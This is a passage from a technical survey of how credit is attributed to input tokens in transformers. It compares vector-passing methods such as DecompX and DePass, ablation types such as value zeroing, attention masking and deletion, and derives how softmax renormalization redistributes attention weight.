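Ferrando and colleagues also ran ALTI on ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Its rankings agreed more across the copies than the gradient methods' rankings did. This counts in ALTI's favor, though a method can be consistently wrong. They note that ALTI is limited because it stops at the last layer's vector and ignores the classifier applied to it, so it can't distinguish tokens that support the predicted class from tokens that support another.

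### Passing vectors instead of shares

Multiplying matrices of shares can assign credit to the wrong token, whichever measure defines the shares. Suppose a position holds (1, 0) from one input token and (0, 1) from another, and each has half the credit. If the next layer's value matrix keeps only the first coordinate, everything it passes on from this position came from the first token, but the product of shares still assigns half of it to the second.

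Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every position, they store one piece for each input token k, and these pieces sum to the position's vector. To pass through a head, each piece goes through the value and output matrices and gets multiplied by the observed attention weight. The new piece for token k at the destination is the sum of the results over all source positions:

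z_k = a_1 v_{1,k} + a_2 v_{2,k} + … + a_n v_{n,k}

where v_{j,k} is the part of source j's value vector that came from input token k. The learned biases belong to no token, so DecompX hands them out in proportion to the absolute dot product of each piece with the bias. The pieces then sum to the model's true vectors at every layer.

DecompX handles the feedforward layer by replacing its nonlinear function f with a straight line through zero and the point (x, f(x)), where x is the full input. Each token's piece of x is multiplied by the line's slope, f(x)/x. The results add up to f(x), but because the slope depends on the full input, it can hide a single token's effect. For example, ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If one token supplies 2 and another supplies −3, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both tokens get zero credit, even though the output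 would have been 2 without the second token.

The pieces can go on through the classifier, so each token ends up with a positive or negative contribution to each class. Modarressi and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the most important tokens with BERT's mask token at several rates and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability:

| Dataset | GlobEnc | ALTI | Integrated gradients | DecompX |
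|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.307 | 0.416 | 0.340 | 0.627 |
| MNLI | 0.498 | 0.515 | 0.579 | 0.703 |
| QNLI | 0.342 | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.453 |
| HateXplain | 0.401 | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.612 |

Only part of this lead comes from passing vectors between layers. When parts of DecompX were removed one at a time, leaving out the classifier hurt more than leaving out the feedforward layers or the biases. ALTI and GlobEnc have no access to the classifier, so the table compares a method that explains a particular class with methods that explain a vector. A fairer comparison leaves the classifier, the feedforward layers and the biases out of DecompX. It still beat GlobEnc without them, so keeping the vectors does help.

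*DePass* applies the same idea to language models that write text. It holds the attention weights, the normalization scales and the activation of every feedforward neuron at their observed values. It differs from DecompX mainly in how it divides a neuron's output among the pieces. It computes the dot product of each piece with the neuron's input weights, then applies a softmax over the pieces to get their shares. If three pieces have dot products of 2, 0 and 0, they get 79%, 11% and 11% of the neuron's output. Tokens that supplied nothing to the neuron therefore still receive credit, as do tokens whose pieces have negative dot products.

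The softmax rule nevertheless worked better than two linear rules. In tests of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", removing the 10% of tokens that the softmax rule ranked highest cut the probability of the right answer by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% for a proportional rule close to DecompX's. *DePass* acknowledges that the softmax rule is a heuristic.

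DePass's main token-removal tests use the factual prompts and a name-completion task, with Llama 2 13B as the main model alongside several smaller Llama and Qwen models. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer considerably more than removing those chosen by gradient methods, raw attention or rollout. When the model received only the top-ranked tokens, all methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly better. The tests don't include ALTI or DecompX, the most closely related methods, so they don't show whether DePass improves on them.

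In a further experiment, adding a false statement to the prompt cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions from the CounterFact dataset from 57.5% to 10.2%. TACS, an existing method that removes tokens whose internal vectors a trained classifier labels untruthful, raised accuracy to 25.7%. Removing the same number of tokens, but choosing them by tracing those vectors back to the input with DePass, gave 43.1%. DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

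The information flow routes method, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, returns to scalar scores. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes it as passing credit backward from the output through the residual stream, in amounts based on Manhattan length, and scoring individual components as well as tokens. The scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish components that suppress an answer from those that promote it. The method also traces only what heads read through their value vectors and treats the attention weights as given.

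### What freezing leaves out

The methods differ in what they pass from layer to layer, but all of them hold the attention weights at their observed values:

| Method | What passes between layers | Held at the observed values |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, attention flow | Attention weights mixed with the identity | Attention weights |
| GlobEnc | Norms | Attention weights, both normalization scales |
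| ALTI | Shares based on distance | Attention weights, first normalization scale |
| Information flow routes | Unsigned amounts | Attention weights |
| DecompX | Vectors | Attention weights, normalization scales, slopes of the nonlinear functions |
| DePass | Vectors | Attention weights, normalization scales, neuron activations |

Within a single head, masking a token changes the other weights only through the shared softmax denominator. In deeper layers, the scores change as well, because the queries and keys are computed from the outputs of earlier layers. Masking a token in an early layer can therefore change which tokens a later head attends to.

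In the two-token example, if we stop the second position from reading the first token in layer 1 only, its mixed row there becomes (0, 1). If the weights in layer 2 stay at (0.6, 0.4), the first token's credit drops from 0.58 to 0.30. But the second position computes its layer-2 query from its vector after layer 1. It may have attended to the first token in layer 2 only because of information it read from that token in layer 1. Without that information, the layer-2 weights might become (0.1, 0.9), the mixed row (0.05, 0.95), and the credit 0.05.

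The observed matrices contain the weight 0.6 but not how it depends on the layer below. A model whose layer-2 weights never change and one whose weights shift to (0.1, 0.9) can therefore have identical matrices on this input, and rollout gives the first token 0.58 in both.

The same gap exists when a method passes exact vectors. Write A for the second layer's weights and H for the value vectors that it reads, so that its output is AH. A change in the first layer changes both, by ΔA and ΔH, and the output changes by

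A ΔH + ΔA H + ΔA ΔH

With A frozen, only the first term remains. DecompX and DePass can track ΔH far better than rollout, but both set ΔA to zero. A token that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends therefore gets no attribution through that head. Each further layer adds more of these omitted terms.

How much this matters depends on the model and the input. The deletion tests above reran the model with all its attention weights recomputed, so a good score means that the ranking of tokens often survives the omission. The tests use only that ranking, so they don't show whether the amounts attributed to each token are right.

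The omitted route is central in one known case. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Alice". Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a group of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and others pass this information to the last position. There it changes the queries of the heads that copy a name, so that they attend less to "Bob". If the copying heads' weights are frozen, the heads that changed those queries receive no credit for that effect.

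Chen and colleagues built a method that also traces credit through queries and keys. When it traced back from the copying heads, the heads that steer them were among the main influences on their queries in all 300 runs. The method ranked "Alice" or its equivalent as the most important token on 97 of 100 prompts, compared with 21 when it followed credit through keys alone. Part of that difference came from the start token, which often ranked first in the keys-only version. With the start token excluded, the counts were 98 and 58. Chen and colleagues didn't run a version that follows values alone, so their figures don't measure what DecompX or DePass would lose on this task.

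## Removing a token: what each ablation holds fixed

Rollout, ALTI and DecompX all divide up an output that the model has already computed. In an ablation, a researcher instead removes a token, computes a new output and measures the difference. There are several ways to remove source j, and they differ in what happens to j's attention weight.

The example head's output is (0.7, 0.2). Setting B's value vector to zero gives (0.3, 0.2). Setting B's score to minus infinity gives (0.375, 0.25), because the remaining exponentials sum to 16 instead of 20 and the weights on S, C and D rise to 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. This raises the second coordinate even though B contributed nothing to it.

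The table starts with the ablations that leave most of the computation alone.

| Ablation of source j | Operation | Scores | Other tokens' weights | Sum of the weights | Other tokens' keys and values | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | Set v_j to zero | Fixed | Fixed | 1 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weight zeroing | Set a_j to zero after the softmax | Fixed | Fixed | 1 − a_j | Fixed | Fixed |
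| Attention masking | Set s_j to minus infinity before the softmax | Only s_j changes | All rise by the same factor | 1 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Deletion | Take the token out of the input and rerun the model | Change | Change | 1 | Change | Later tokens move up |
| Counterfactual replacement | Put another token in its place and rerun the model | Change | Change | 1 | Change | Fixed if the lengths match |

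Value zeroing, weight zeroing and masking act inside a layer, and their rows describe only that layer. Later layers receive a changed input and compute new scores from it, unless the researcher freezes their attention patterns. Deletion and replacement act on the input. Their rows describe the layers after the first, because in the first layer another token's key and value depend only on that token and its position.

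### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing before they adapted it to speech. To measure how much destination i depends on source j in a given layer, they replace v_j with a zero vector in every head and leave all the scores and weights as they were. They then compute the rest of the layer, which gives an alternative output vector for position i, and compare it with the original output x̃_i:

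C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i without j, x̃_i)

This is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Computing it for every pair of positions gives one matrix of scores per layer.

Value zeroing changes the output of each head from z to z − a_j v_j, so it removes from that head's output exactly the weighted value that the fixed-weight split assigns to j. It does not redistribute any weight. In the example head, zeroing B's value leaves B's weight at 0.20, but that weight now multiplies a zero vector. Mohebbi and colleagues describe the new output as one that has excluded token j from the mixing, but this is true only of j's value, because j's key still competes with the others in the softmax. Zeroing the value of S changes nothing, because it was already zero, but masking S multiplies the head output by 2.5, to (1.75, 0.5).

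Value zeroing deliberately leaves the keys and queries unchanged. Removing a token's vector from a layer's input changes the queries and keys, and so the attention pattern. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that the new weights then no longer match those of the original context, so ablating the input can't reliably show how the model mixed that context. With value zeroing, the token keeps its identity within the layer but contributes nothing to the other tokens' representations.

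Holding the attention weights fixed is reasonable if the question is what a layer collected with the weights it had. But it excludes by definition any influence a token has through its key, including how a token's large weight keeps the other weights small.

Value zeroing captures effects that the norm of the weighted value misses. In BERT, the head's output passes through the residual connection, a layer normalization, the feedforward layer and a second normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues' extended split and GlobEnc both leave out the feedforward layer's output. Value zeroing recomputes all of these steps, so a weighted value with a small norm can get a high score if the feedforward layer responds strongly to it.

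The cosine distance also changes which pieces count as large. Suppose the example head is the only one in its layer and the residual vector at the destination is (3, 0). Leaving out the normalizations and the feedforward layer, the output is (3.7, 0.2). Without B's value it is (3.3, 0.2), a distance of about 0.00002. Without D's value it is (3.7, 0), a distance of about 0.0015. D scores roughly 70 times as high as B, although its weighted value is half as long, because B's piece is parallel to the residual vector and removing it barely changes the output's direction. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated their main test with Euclidean distance and with a rank-based distance and saw the same pattern, so their findings don't seem to depend on the cosine.

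### How well value zeroing finds the relevant word

Their tests used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word decides which version is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb has to be "do" rather than "does" because of "pictures", which they call the cue word. They took five BLiMP datasets on number agreement, 4,276 items in all, hid the word that had to agree, and had BERT predict it. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on half of the items and used the other half as the test set. BERT's accuracy was 96% before fine-tuning and 99% after.

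Since nothing else in the sentence settles the answer, an accurate model must be using the cue. For each layer, Mohebbi and colleagues measured the share of each method's total score at the hidden word that went to the cue. Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other methods did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and norms did much better than raw weights. When the norms also included the residual connection and layer normalization, the cue seemed to hardly matter. Value zeroing also gave the cue the largest share in RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two models related to BERT.

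The low scores with the residual connection are relevant to the low context-mixing ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT. Mohebbi and colleagues object that the residual vector dominates this ratio and already contains context from earlier layers. Value zeroing leaves the residual vector in place and never scores it, so its results describe only what the layer's attention contributes. The cue can therefore have a high value zeroing score even in a layer that changes the vector very little.

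Two further tests compared the scores with evidence from outside the attention layer. For the probing test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell singular from plural using the hidden word's vector at each layer, then correlated the classifiers' success with each method's cue scores. For the faithfulness test, they blanked out one input token at a time, recorded the drop in the probability of the correct word, and correlated the drops with each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout. The table gives rank correlations for BERT.

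| Score | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blanking out, pre-trained | Blanking out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual connection and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
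| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The probing result is weaker than it looks. It compares only a dozen layers, and the classifiers did steadily better with depth, so any score that tends to rise through the network would correlate with their performance. The gap between value zeroing and plain norms is small given so few data points. GlobEnc and ALTI were also tested without the rollout step they were designed to use.

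Blanking out a token makes the model recompute every attention weight, so the faithfulness test is the only one of the three that could reveal an effect of redistribution. Value zeroing agrees with it best, but a correlation of 0.26 or 0.31 leaves most of the ranking unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from the fixed weights and some from rollout, but the experiments don't separate the two.

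In the speech study, the models split audio into short frames, and a word covers 19 of them on average. To remove a whole word, Mohebbi and colleagues zeroed the value vectors of all its frames at once. This raises no new difficulty, because the weighted values add. Masking the word would instead shift the combined weight of all its frames to the rest of the recording.

### Setting weights to zero

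Weight zeroing sets a_j to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights alone. The head output is z − a_j v_j, the same as under value zeroing. The two operations differ when the model keeps running, because each source has one value vector per head, shared by all destinations, but a separate weight for each destination. Zeroing one weight therefore removes the source's contribution to one destination, while zeroing the value vector removes its contribution to all of them.

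After weight zeroing, the remaining weights no longer sum to one. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) gives the main argument against leaving them that way. It studies text classifiers from before transformers became standard, in which a final attention layer combines word or sentence vectors into one document vector and a linear layer classifies it. Without rescaling, the document vector shrinks toward zero in a way that never happened in training, and the classifier's response may be a poor guide to its normal behavior. Serrano and Smith therefore rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one.

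Their worry applies equally to value zeroing, which produces the same shortened vector. It is less pressing in a transformer, where heads often add almost nothing. Zeroing B's value in the example head gives exactly the output the head would produce if B's weight of 0.20 went to S, and such a head ordinarily attends to S. As with norms, the exception is a head whose value vectors share a large component.

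Zeroing a token's weight and rescaling the rest gives the same weights as masking the token before the softmax, so their experiments are an early form of masking. They compared removing the sentence with the largest weight with removing a random other sentence, in models that usually attended over ten or fewer sentences. On each of their four datasets of reviews and questions, the predicted class stayed the same after either removal for 84 to 90% of documents, and changed only when the top sentence was removed for 8 to 12%.

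Serrano and Smith were surprised that the most attended sentence mattered so rarely, and suggested that several sentences often carry the same evidence. Rescaling makes such redundancy harder to see because it redistributes the removed sentence's weight among the remaining ones. If every sentence supplied the same value vector, removing any one of them and rescaling would leave the output unchanged.

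They also removed sentences or words in order of importance until the decision changed. In 10 of their 16 models with context-dependent word vectors, ranking the inputs by gradient found a smaller set than ranking by attention weight for more than half of the documents. When they had to remove every input, no weight was left to rescale, so they replaced the layer's output with a zero vector. Masking every input also fails, because softmax is undefined when all the scores are minus infinity.

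### Masking before the softmax

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) made masking a standard tool for transformers under the name attention knockout. It extends the mask that hides later tokens so that it also hides a chosen earlier token, in every head of a chosen layer. Because the mask is applied before the softmax, the weights on the remaining tokens rise. The paper describes this as zeroing out the links between two positions, which could suggest that the weights are instead set to zero after the softmax.

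"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" uses attention knockout to find the layers where a model collects the information for a factual answer. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to combine the subject (Beats Music) with the relation (is owned by) before it can predict "Apple" at the last position. The paper tests a 48-layer version of GPT-2 on 1,209 such prompts and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that each model answered correctly. It stops the last position from reading the subject, or from reading the other words, across a window of neighboring layers (nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J), and moves the window through the network.

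Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position reads the relation first, then the subject. The order held for prompts with the subject and relation in different places.

The knockout blocks only the last position's direct attention to the subject. Later positions can still attend to the subject and pass information from it to the last position, so a small drop wouldn't show that the subject is irrelevant. A large drop could come from losing the subject's value vectors, from the larger weights on the other tokens, or from both. Both changes are large in layers where heads attend strongly to the subject. The order of the two peaks is good evidence about where information moves, but the 60% doesn't measure the subject's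 weighted values.

"Knockout" can also mean blocking the whole output of an attention or feedforward layer, as in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) and a later experiment by Geva and colleagues, who set these outputs to zero. This doesn't change individual token weights directly, so there is no weight to redistribute. The results of these layer knockouts also vary by model. Geva and colleagues found that early feedforward layers contribute most to building the subject's vector in their two models, while the 2025 study found early attention layers more important at the last subject token in Qwen-based models.

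### Sending the weight to the first token

Masking raises the remaining weights in proportion to their original values, so the freed weight may go to tokens the head would rarely use so heavily. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this by choosing where the weight goes. Their attention sink ablation lets a position read only itself and the first token, the usual attention sink. Both tokens receive the freed weight, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the same as knocking out every other source.

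If D is the token at the destination in the example head, the ablation lets the head read only S and D. Their exponentials are 12 and 1, so the weights become 0.92 and 0.08, and the output changes from (0.7, 0.2) to (0, 0.31). The contributions of B and C are gone, but D's contribution has grown by half. The ablation stops a head from moving information between positions, but it doesn't reduce the head's output to what D contributed before.

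As evidence that this keeps the model near its usual state, Zhou and colleagues measured how much weight the last position normally gives to these two tokens. The average over all heads and layers was between 63.9% (OLMo-2) and 79.5% (Llama-3.1) in six models of about 7 billion parameters. This supports the choice for typical heads, but the heads most likely to matter for a task often attend elsewhere, and the average doesn't reflect them. The ablation multiplies the two tokens' weights by 1.25 in a head that gives them 80% of its weight, but by ten in a head that gives them only 10%.

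Zhou and colleagues asked why language models complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with the name of an amphibian. On 648 prompt pairs, Llama-3.1 chose the correct one of two answers for 50.5% of the negated prompts. Applying the ablation from a middle layer through the last raised accuracy to 67.8%. Accuracy rose from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral-7B, and it improved in all six models. Reading a prediction directly from a middle layer, which skips all later computation, helped less (53.6 and 61.6% for the same two models). They attribute the errors to late attention heads that rely on word associations regardless of "not".

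These accuracies are for the best layer in each model, chosen on the same prompts, so they are probably a little high. The improvement is still strong evidence that late attention layers cause many of the errors. Zeroing out those layers' outputs would help check whether the extra weight on the two allowed tokens is part of the benefit.

In a second experiment, they applied the ablation to a narrow window of layers and held the attention patterns in all other layers fixed. In Llama-3.1, accuracy fell sharply when the window centered on layer 14 and rose when it centered on layer 17. This ablation redistributes weight inside the window but keeps the weights outside it fixed, so it can't detect an ablated layer's influence on attention patterns after the window.

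### Deleting the token

Deleting a token and rerunning the model removes one term from the softmax in every head and changes the scores and values in every layer after the first.

Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. Models use positions to compute scores, so some of the change may come from the shift rather than the token's content. Masking can separate these effects. If a researcher masks token j for all other positions in every layer, no other position's vector can depend on j. The remaining positions then compute what they would have computed without j, except that they keep their original position numbers. Masking j in only one layer is a much weaker intervention, because information from j still reaches other positions through the other layers.

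*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion with masking in a single layer. Its method, AttriCoT, is meant to find which earlier steps of a reasoning model's written-out thinking led to each later step. AttriCoT splits the prompt and the model's output into units such as sentences or paragraphs, deletes one unit at a time, measures how much the log probability of each later unit falls, and fits a linear model to the results. Deletion takes one full run of the model per unit.

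As an alternative that takes less compute, they ran the full model only once and masked each unit within a single transformer block. In each head they dropped the unit's scores and value vectors and divided the remaining weights by one minus the unit's total weight. They call this an approximation to deletion because removing a unit would also change the keys and values of later units, which they left unchanged. To turn the altered attention output into a prediction, they passed it through that block's feedforward layer and then directly to the model's output layer, skipping any blocks in between. In a second version, they also trained this short path on 10 examples to imitate AttriCoT's log probabilities.

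They tested each ranking by deleting the top-ranked units, up to 20% of those before the unit being explained, and measuring the area under the curve of the drop in log probability. A larger area is better. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (DS) and for Qwen3-8B. Thought Anchors, an earlier method, also deletes units here but measures how much the model's token predictions shift overall. The prompting row shows the best score from asking a language model to rank the units.

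| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Prompting, best version | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Masking in one block | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| Masking in one block, trained | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

Masking in one block did about half as well as AttriCoT or worse, even though the table uses the best of five blocks for each model. The choice of block made a large difference, with the untrained version scoring between 31.5 and 65.7 in DS-Qwen3-8B. Training improved the result in 12 of 20 cases but raised the best score only for DS-Qwen-14B. Wei and colleagues didn't apply the masking method to their other four datasets.

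The gap could have causes other than rescaling the weights. The low-compute method ignores how units influence each other's keys and values, removes the unit from only one block, and skips the blocks in between, any of which could account for it. The test favors AttriCoT, which ranks units by deleting them, because the test also deletes units.

Deletion also makes it harder to compare a later sentence token by token, because its tokens move to different positions and must be matched up. Text near the gap may also split into different tokens, for example when a newline merges with its new neighbor. Wei and colleagues report that the original matching procedure in Thought Anchors often failed for this reason, and they wrote a more robust one. AttriCoT avoids most of these problems by averaging the log probabilities of the given unit's own tokens.

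### Replacing the token

Counterfactual replacement puts another token in j's place. If the replacement has the same number of tokens, every other token keeps its position. Both the weights and the content change. The result compares j with its replacement rather than with its absence, so it depends on which replacement the researcher picks. Replacing a word with an "unknown" marker, as in the faithfulness test of value zeroing, is also a counterfactual replacement, using a token that is meant to be uninformative.

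A researcher can also replace only part of what a token supplies. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied short biographies in which several words reveal a person's gender, to see which of these words a model relies on to predict the last pronoun. They made a version of each text with every such word switched to the opposite gender, so "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress". The replacement names had the same number of tokens as the originals. They ran the model on the altered text and stored its value vectors. Then they ran the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the stored one, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct pronoun.

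They replaced the value vector rather than the token because a new token would also change the attention pattern, which they treat as a confounding factor. The same reasoning led to value zeroing, and the two operations share the same limit. Suppose the replacement for B in the example head has an exponentiated score of 2 instead of 4, and the value (−2, 0). Swapping only the value gives the output (−0.1, 0.2). Swapping the score too lowers the denominator to 18 and gives (0.11, 0.22). The first coordinate changes sign because the new token would have received less weight than B.

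Amirzadeh and colleagues found that BERT relies mainly on the first gendered word and GPT-2 on the last, and value zeroing identified the same words. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of using a zero vector, which a trained model may never produce. Both methods freeze the attention weights, so the agreement can't rule out an effect of freezing them.

All the gendered words in the altered texts were switched at once, so a stored value vector from a later layer may already contain information from the other switched words. A large drop at one position therefore shows that gender information passes through that position in that layer, but the word there may not be its only source. Switching one word at a time would avoid this, but the texts would contradict themselves.

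## Calculating the effect of redistributed weight

Masking the start token S multiplies the example head's output by 2.5, although S's weighted value is zero. The change comes entirely from softmax renormalization, which redistributes S's weight to the other tokens. A researcher can calculate this change from the weights, value vectors and output already recorded for a fixed-weight split.

### The masking identity

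First separate source j from the rest of the sum:

z = a_j v_j + Σ_{k≠j} a_k v_k

Masking j removes exp(s_j) from the softmax denominator. That term was a fraction a_j of the total, so the denominator shrinks by the factor 1 − a_j, and every other weight grows from a_k to a_k / (1 − a_j). The new output is

Σ_{k≠j} a_k v_k / (1 − a_j) = (z − a_j v_j) / (1 − a_j) = m_j

This is the average of the others, a weighted average of the remaining value vectors with weights that again sum to one. The original output was a mixture of v_j and this average:

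z = a_j v_j + (1 − a_j) m_j

Subtracting the old output from the new one gives the effect of masking:

m_j − z = m_j − a_j v_j − (1 − a_j) m_j
= a_j m_j − a_j v_j
= a_j (m_j − v_j)

A second form uses z instead of m_j. Subtracting v_j from both sides of the mixture gives z − v_j = (1 − a_j)(m_j − v_j), so

m_j − z = a_j / (1 − a_j) × (z − v_j)

The fixed-weight split accounts for −a_j v_j, which is also the whole effect of value zeroing. It omits a_j m_j, the contribution from redistributed weight. When token j is masked, the softmax redistributes its weight a_j among the other tokens, which adds a_j times the weighted average of their value vectors, m_j.

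If the weights stay fixed and m_j replaces v_j, the identity gives the output a_j m_j + (1 − a_j) m_j = m_j, the same as under masking. Within one head, masking therefore differs from value zeroing only in replacing v_j with m_j, the output the head would produce from the other tokens alone, rather than with zero.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) uses the same rescaling for the first token of a text, in a model that relates that token's weight to the length of the head's output. If the first token's value vector is zero, the output is z = (1 − a_1) m_1, which shrinks in proportion to the token's weight.

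Masking effects take little more computation than the split, since each one needs a subtraction and a multiplication but no further run of the model. The division can be inaccurate when a_j is close to one. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. A weight of 0.997 is rounded to 0.996, which makes 1 − a_j about 30% too large. Recomputing the softmax from the scores, with s_j set to minus infinity, avoids this error.

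### All four tokens of the example head

For token B, the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors is ((0.7, 0.2) − (0.4, 0)) / 0.8 = (0.375, 0.25). The missing term is 0.20 times that average, or (0.075, 0.05), and adding it to −a_j v_j = (−0.4, 0) gives (−0.325, 0.05). The table below shows the results of the same steps for all four tokens.

| Masked token | Average of the others, m_j | Fixed-weight part, −a_j v_j | Missing term, a_j m_j | Change in output | Norm of the change |
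|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (1.75, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (1.05, 0.30) | (1.05, 0.30) | 1.09 |
| B | (0.375, 0.25) | (−0.4, 0) | (0.075, 0.05) | (−0.325, 0.05) | 0.33 |
| C | (0.471, 0.235) | (−0.3, 0) | (0.071, 0.035) | (−0.229, 0.035) | 0.23 |
| D | (0.737, 0) | (0, −0.2) | (0.037, 0) | (0.037, −0.20) | 0.20 |

S moves from last to first, while B, C and D keep their order. The missing term is small for those three because their attention weights are small. For S, it is the entire effect, because v_S is zero. Removing S changes the output by 1.5z, so the output with S is 40% as long as it would be without S.

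The two calculations can also give opposite signs. Changing S's value vector to (0.5, 0) raises the output to (1.0, 0.2). S's weighted value is now (0.3, 0), so the split attributes 30% of the first coordinate to S. Masking S still gives (1.75, 0.50), which raises the first coordinate by 0.75. In general, masking j lowers the output along a direction u only if u · v_j is greater than u · z, so a token with a positive but below-average value along u pulls the output down.

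Masking a token whose value vector equals the head's output has no effect on that output. For example, if a head has two source tokens with the same value vector v and a weight of 0.5 each, its output is v. Masking either token raises the other's weight to 1, so the output is still v. Zeroing either token's value instead leaves 0.5 v. The fixed-weight decomposition attributes half the output to each token, which is a sensible way to divide the sum but doesn't measure the effect of masking a token.

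### Adding a constant to every value vector

Adding the same vector b to every value vector changes the split but not the effect of masking. In the masking identity, v_j and m_j both move by b, so their difference stays the same:

a_j ((m_j + b) − (v_j + b)) = a_j (m_j − v_j)

If the value vectors in a head share a component c, zeroing token j's value removes a_j c as well as j's distinctive contribution. Masking j raises the other tokens' weights by a total of a_j, so a_j c remains in the output.

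The identity also shows that the split comes closest to masking when every value vector is measured from the output z. Token j's piece is then a_j (v_j − z), which is the masking effect with the sign reversed and without the factor 1 / (1 − a_j). The pieces for S, B, C and D are (−0.42, −0.12), (0.26, −0.04), (0.195, −0.03) and (−0.035, 0.19). They sum to zero, so they no longer divide up the output, but they describe how each token shifts it from where it would otherwise be.

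### The gradient with respect to the score

The same pieces appear if one asks how the output responds to a small change in s_j, with the other scores and all the values held fixed. Raising s_j raises a_j at the rate a_j (1 − a_j) and lowers every other weight a_k at the rate a_k a_j. Therefore

∂z/∂s_j = a_j (1 − a_j) v_j − Σ_{k≠j} a_j a_k v_k
= a_j v_j − a_j (a_j v_j + Σ_{k≠j} a_k v_k)
= a_j (v_j − z)

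*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this for a training loss L. If u is the gradient of L with respect to the head output, then the gradient of L with respect to s_j is a_j(u · v_j − u · z), which is the formula above projected onto u. Here u · z is the weighted average of the products u · v_k over all sources k. The paper uses this result to explain how heads learn. Training raises the scores of tokens whose value vectors reduce the loss more than average and lowers the others.

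Comparing this with the second form of the masking identity gives

masking effect = −(∂z/∂s_j) / (1 − a_j)

For S, the gradient is (−0.42, −0.12). Dividing it by 0.4 and reversing the sign gives the masking effect, (1.05, 0.30). The gradient with its sign reversed always has the same direction as the masking effect, but only 1 − a_j times its length. The difference is small for D, which has a weight of 0.05, but for a token with a weight of 0.95, the masking effect is 20 times as long as the gradient.

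Gradients normally predict only small changes, so it may seem surprising that this one gives the effect of setting a score to minus infinity. The reason is that changing s_j never changes the ratios among the other weights. The output always lies on the straight line between v_j and m_j, and if the weight moves from a_j to a′, the output changes by

(a′ − a_j)(v_j − m_j)

In the first example of redistribution, D's score rose and its weight went from 0.05 to 0.24. The formula gives a change in output of 0.19 × ((0, 4) − (0.737, 0)) = (−0.14, 0.76), which matches the earlier result. The formula also covers masking, where a′ = 0.

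However, the output is linear in the weight, not in the score. If the gradient stayed constant, lowering S's score by 5 would change the output by (2.1, 0.6). The true change is (1.03, 0.295), because S's weight has fallen to 0.01 and can barely fall further. Later methods that propagate credit through the softmax have to account for this curvature whenever they use the score gradient to estimate large changes.

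### Removing several tokens

Under value zeroing, the effect of removing B and C together is the sum of their separate effects, (−0.4, 0) + (−0.3, 0) = (−0.7, 0). The effects of masking, however, are generally not additive. Masking both tokens leaves S and D with weights 12/13 and 1/13, so the output is (0, 0.308). This is a change of (−0.7, 0.108), but the effects of masking each token alone sum to (−0.554, 0.085).

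The sum falls short because B and C have the same value vector, so when one is masked, the other partly replaces it. Masking B raises C's weight from 0.15 to 0.1875. If C is masked afterwards, its effect is (−0.375, 0.058), compared with (−0.229, 0.035) when B is present.

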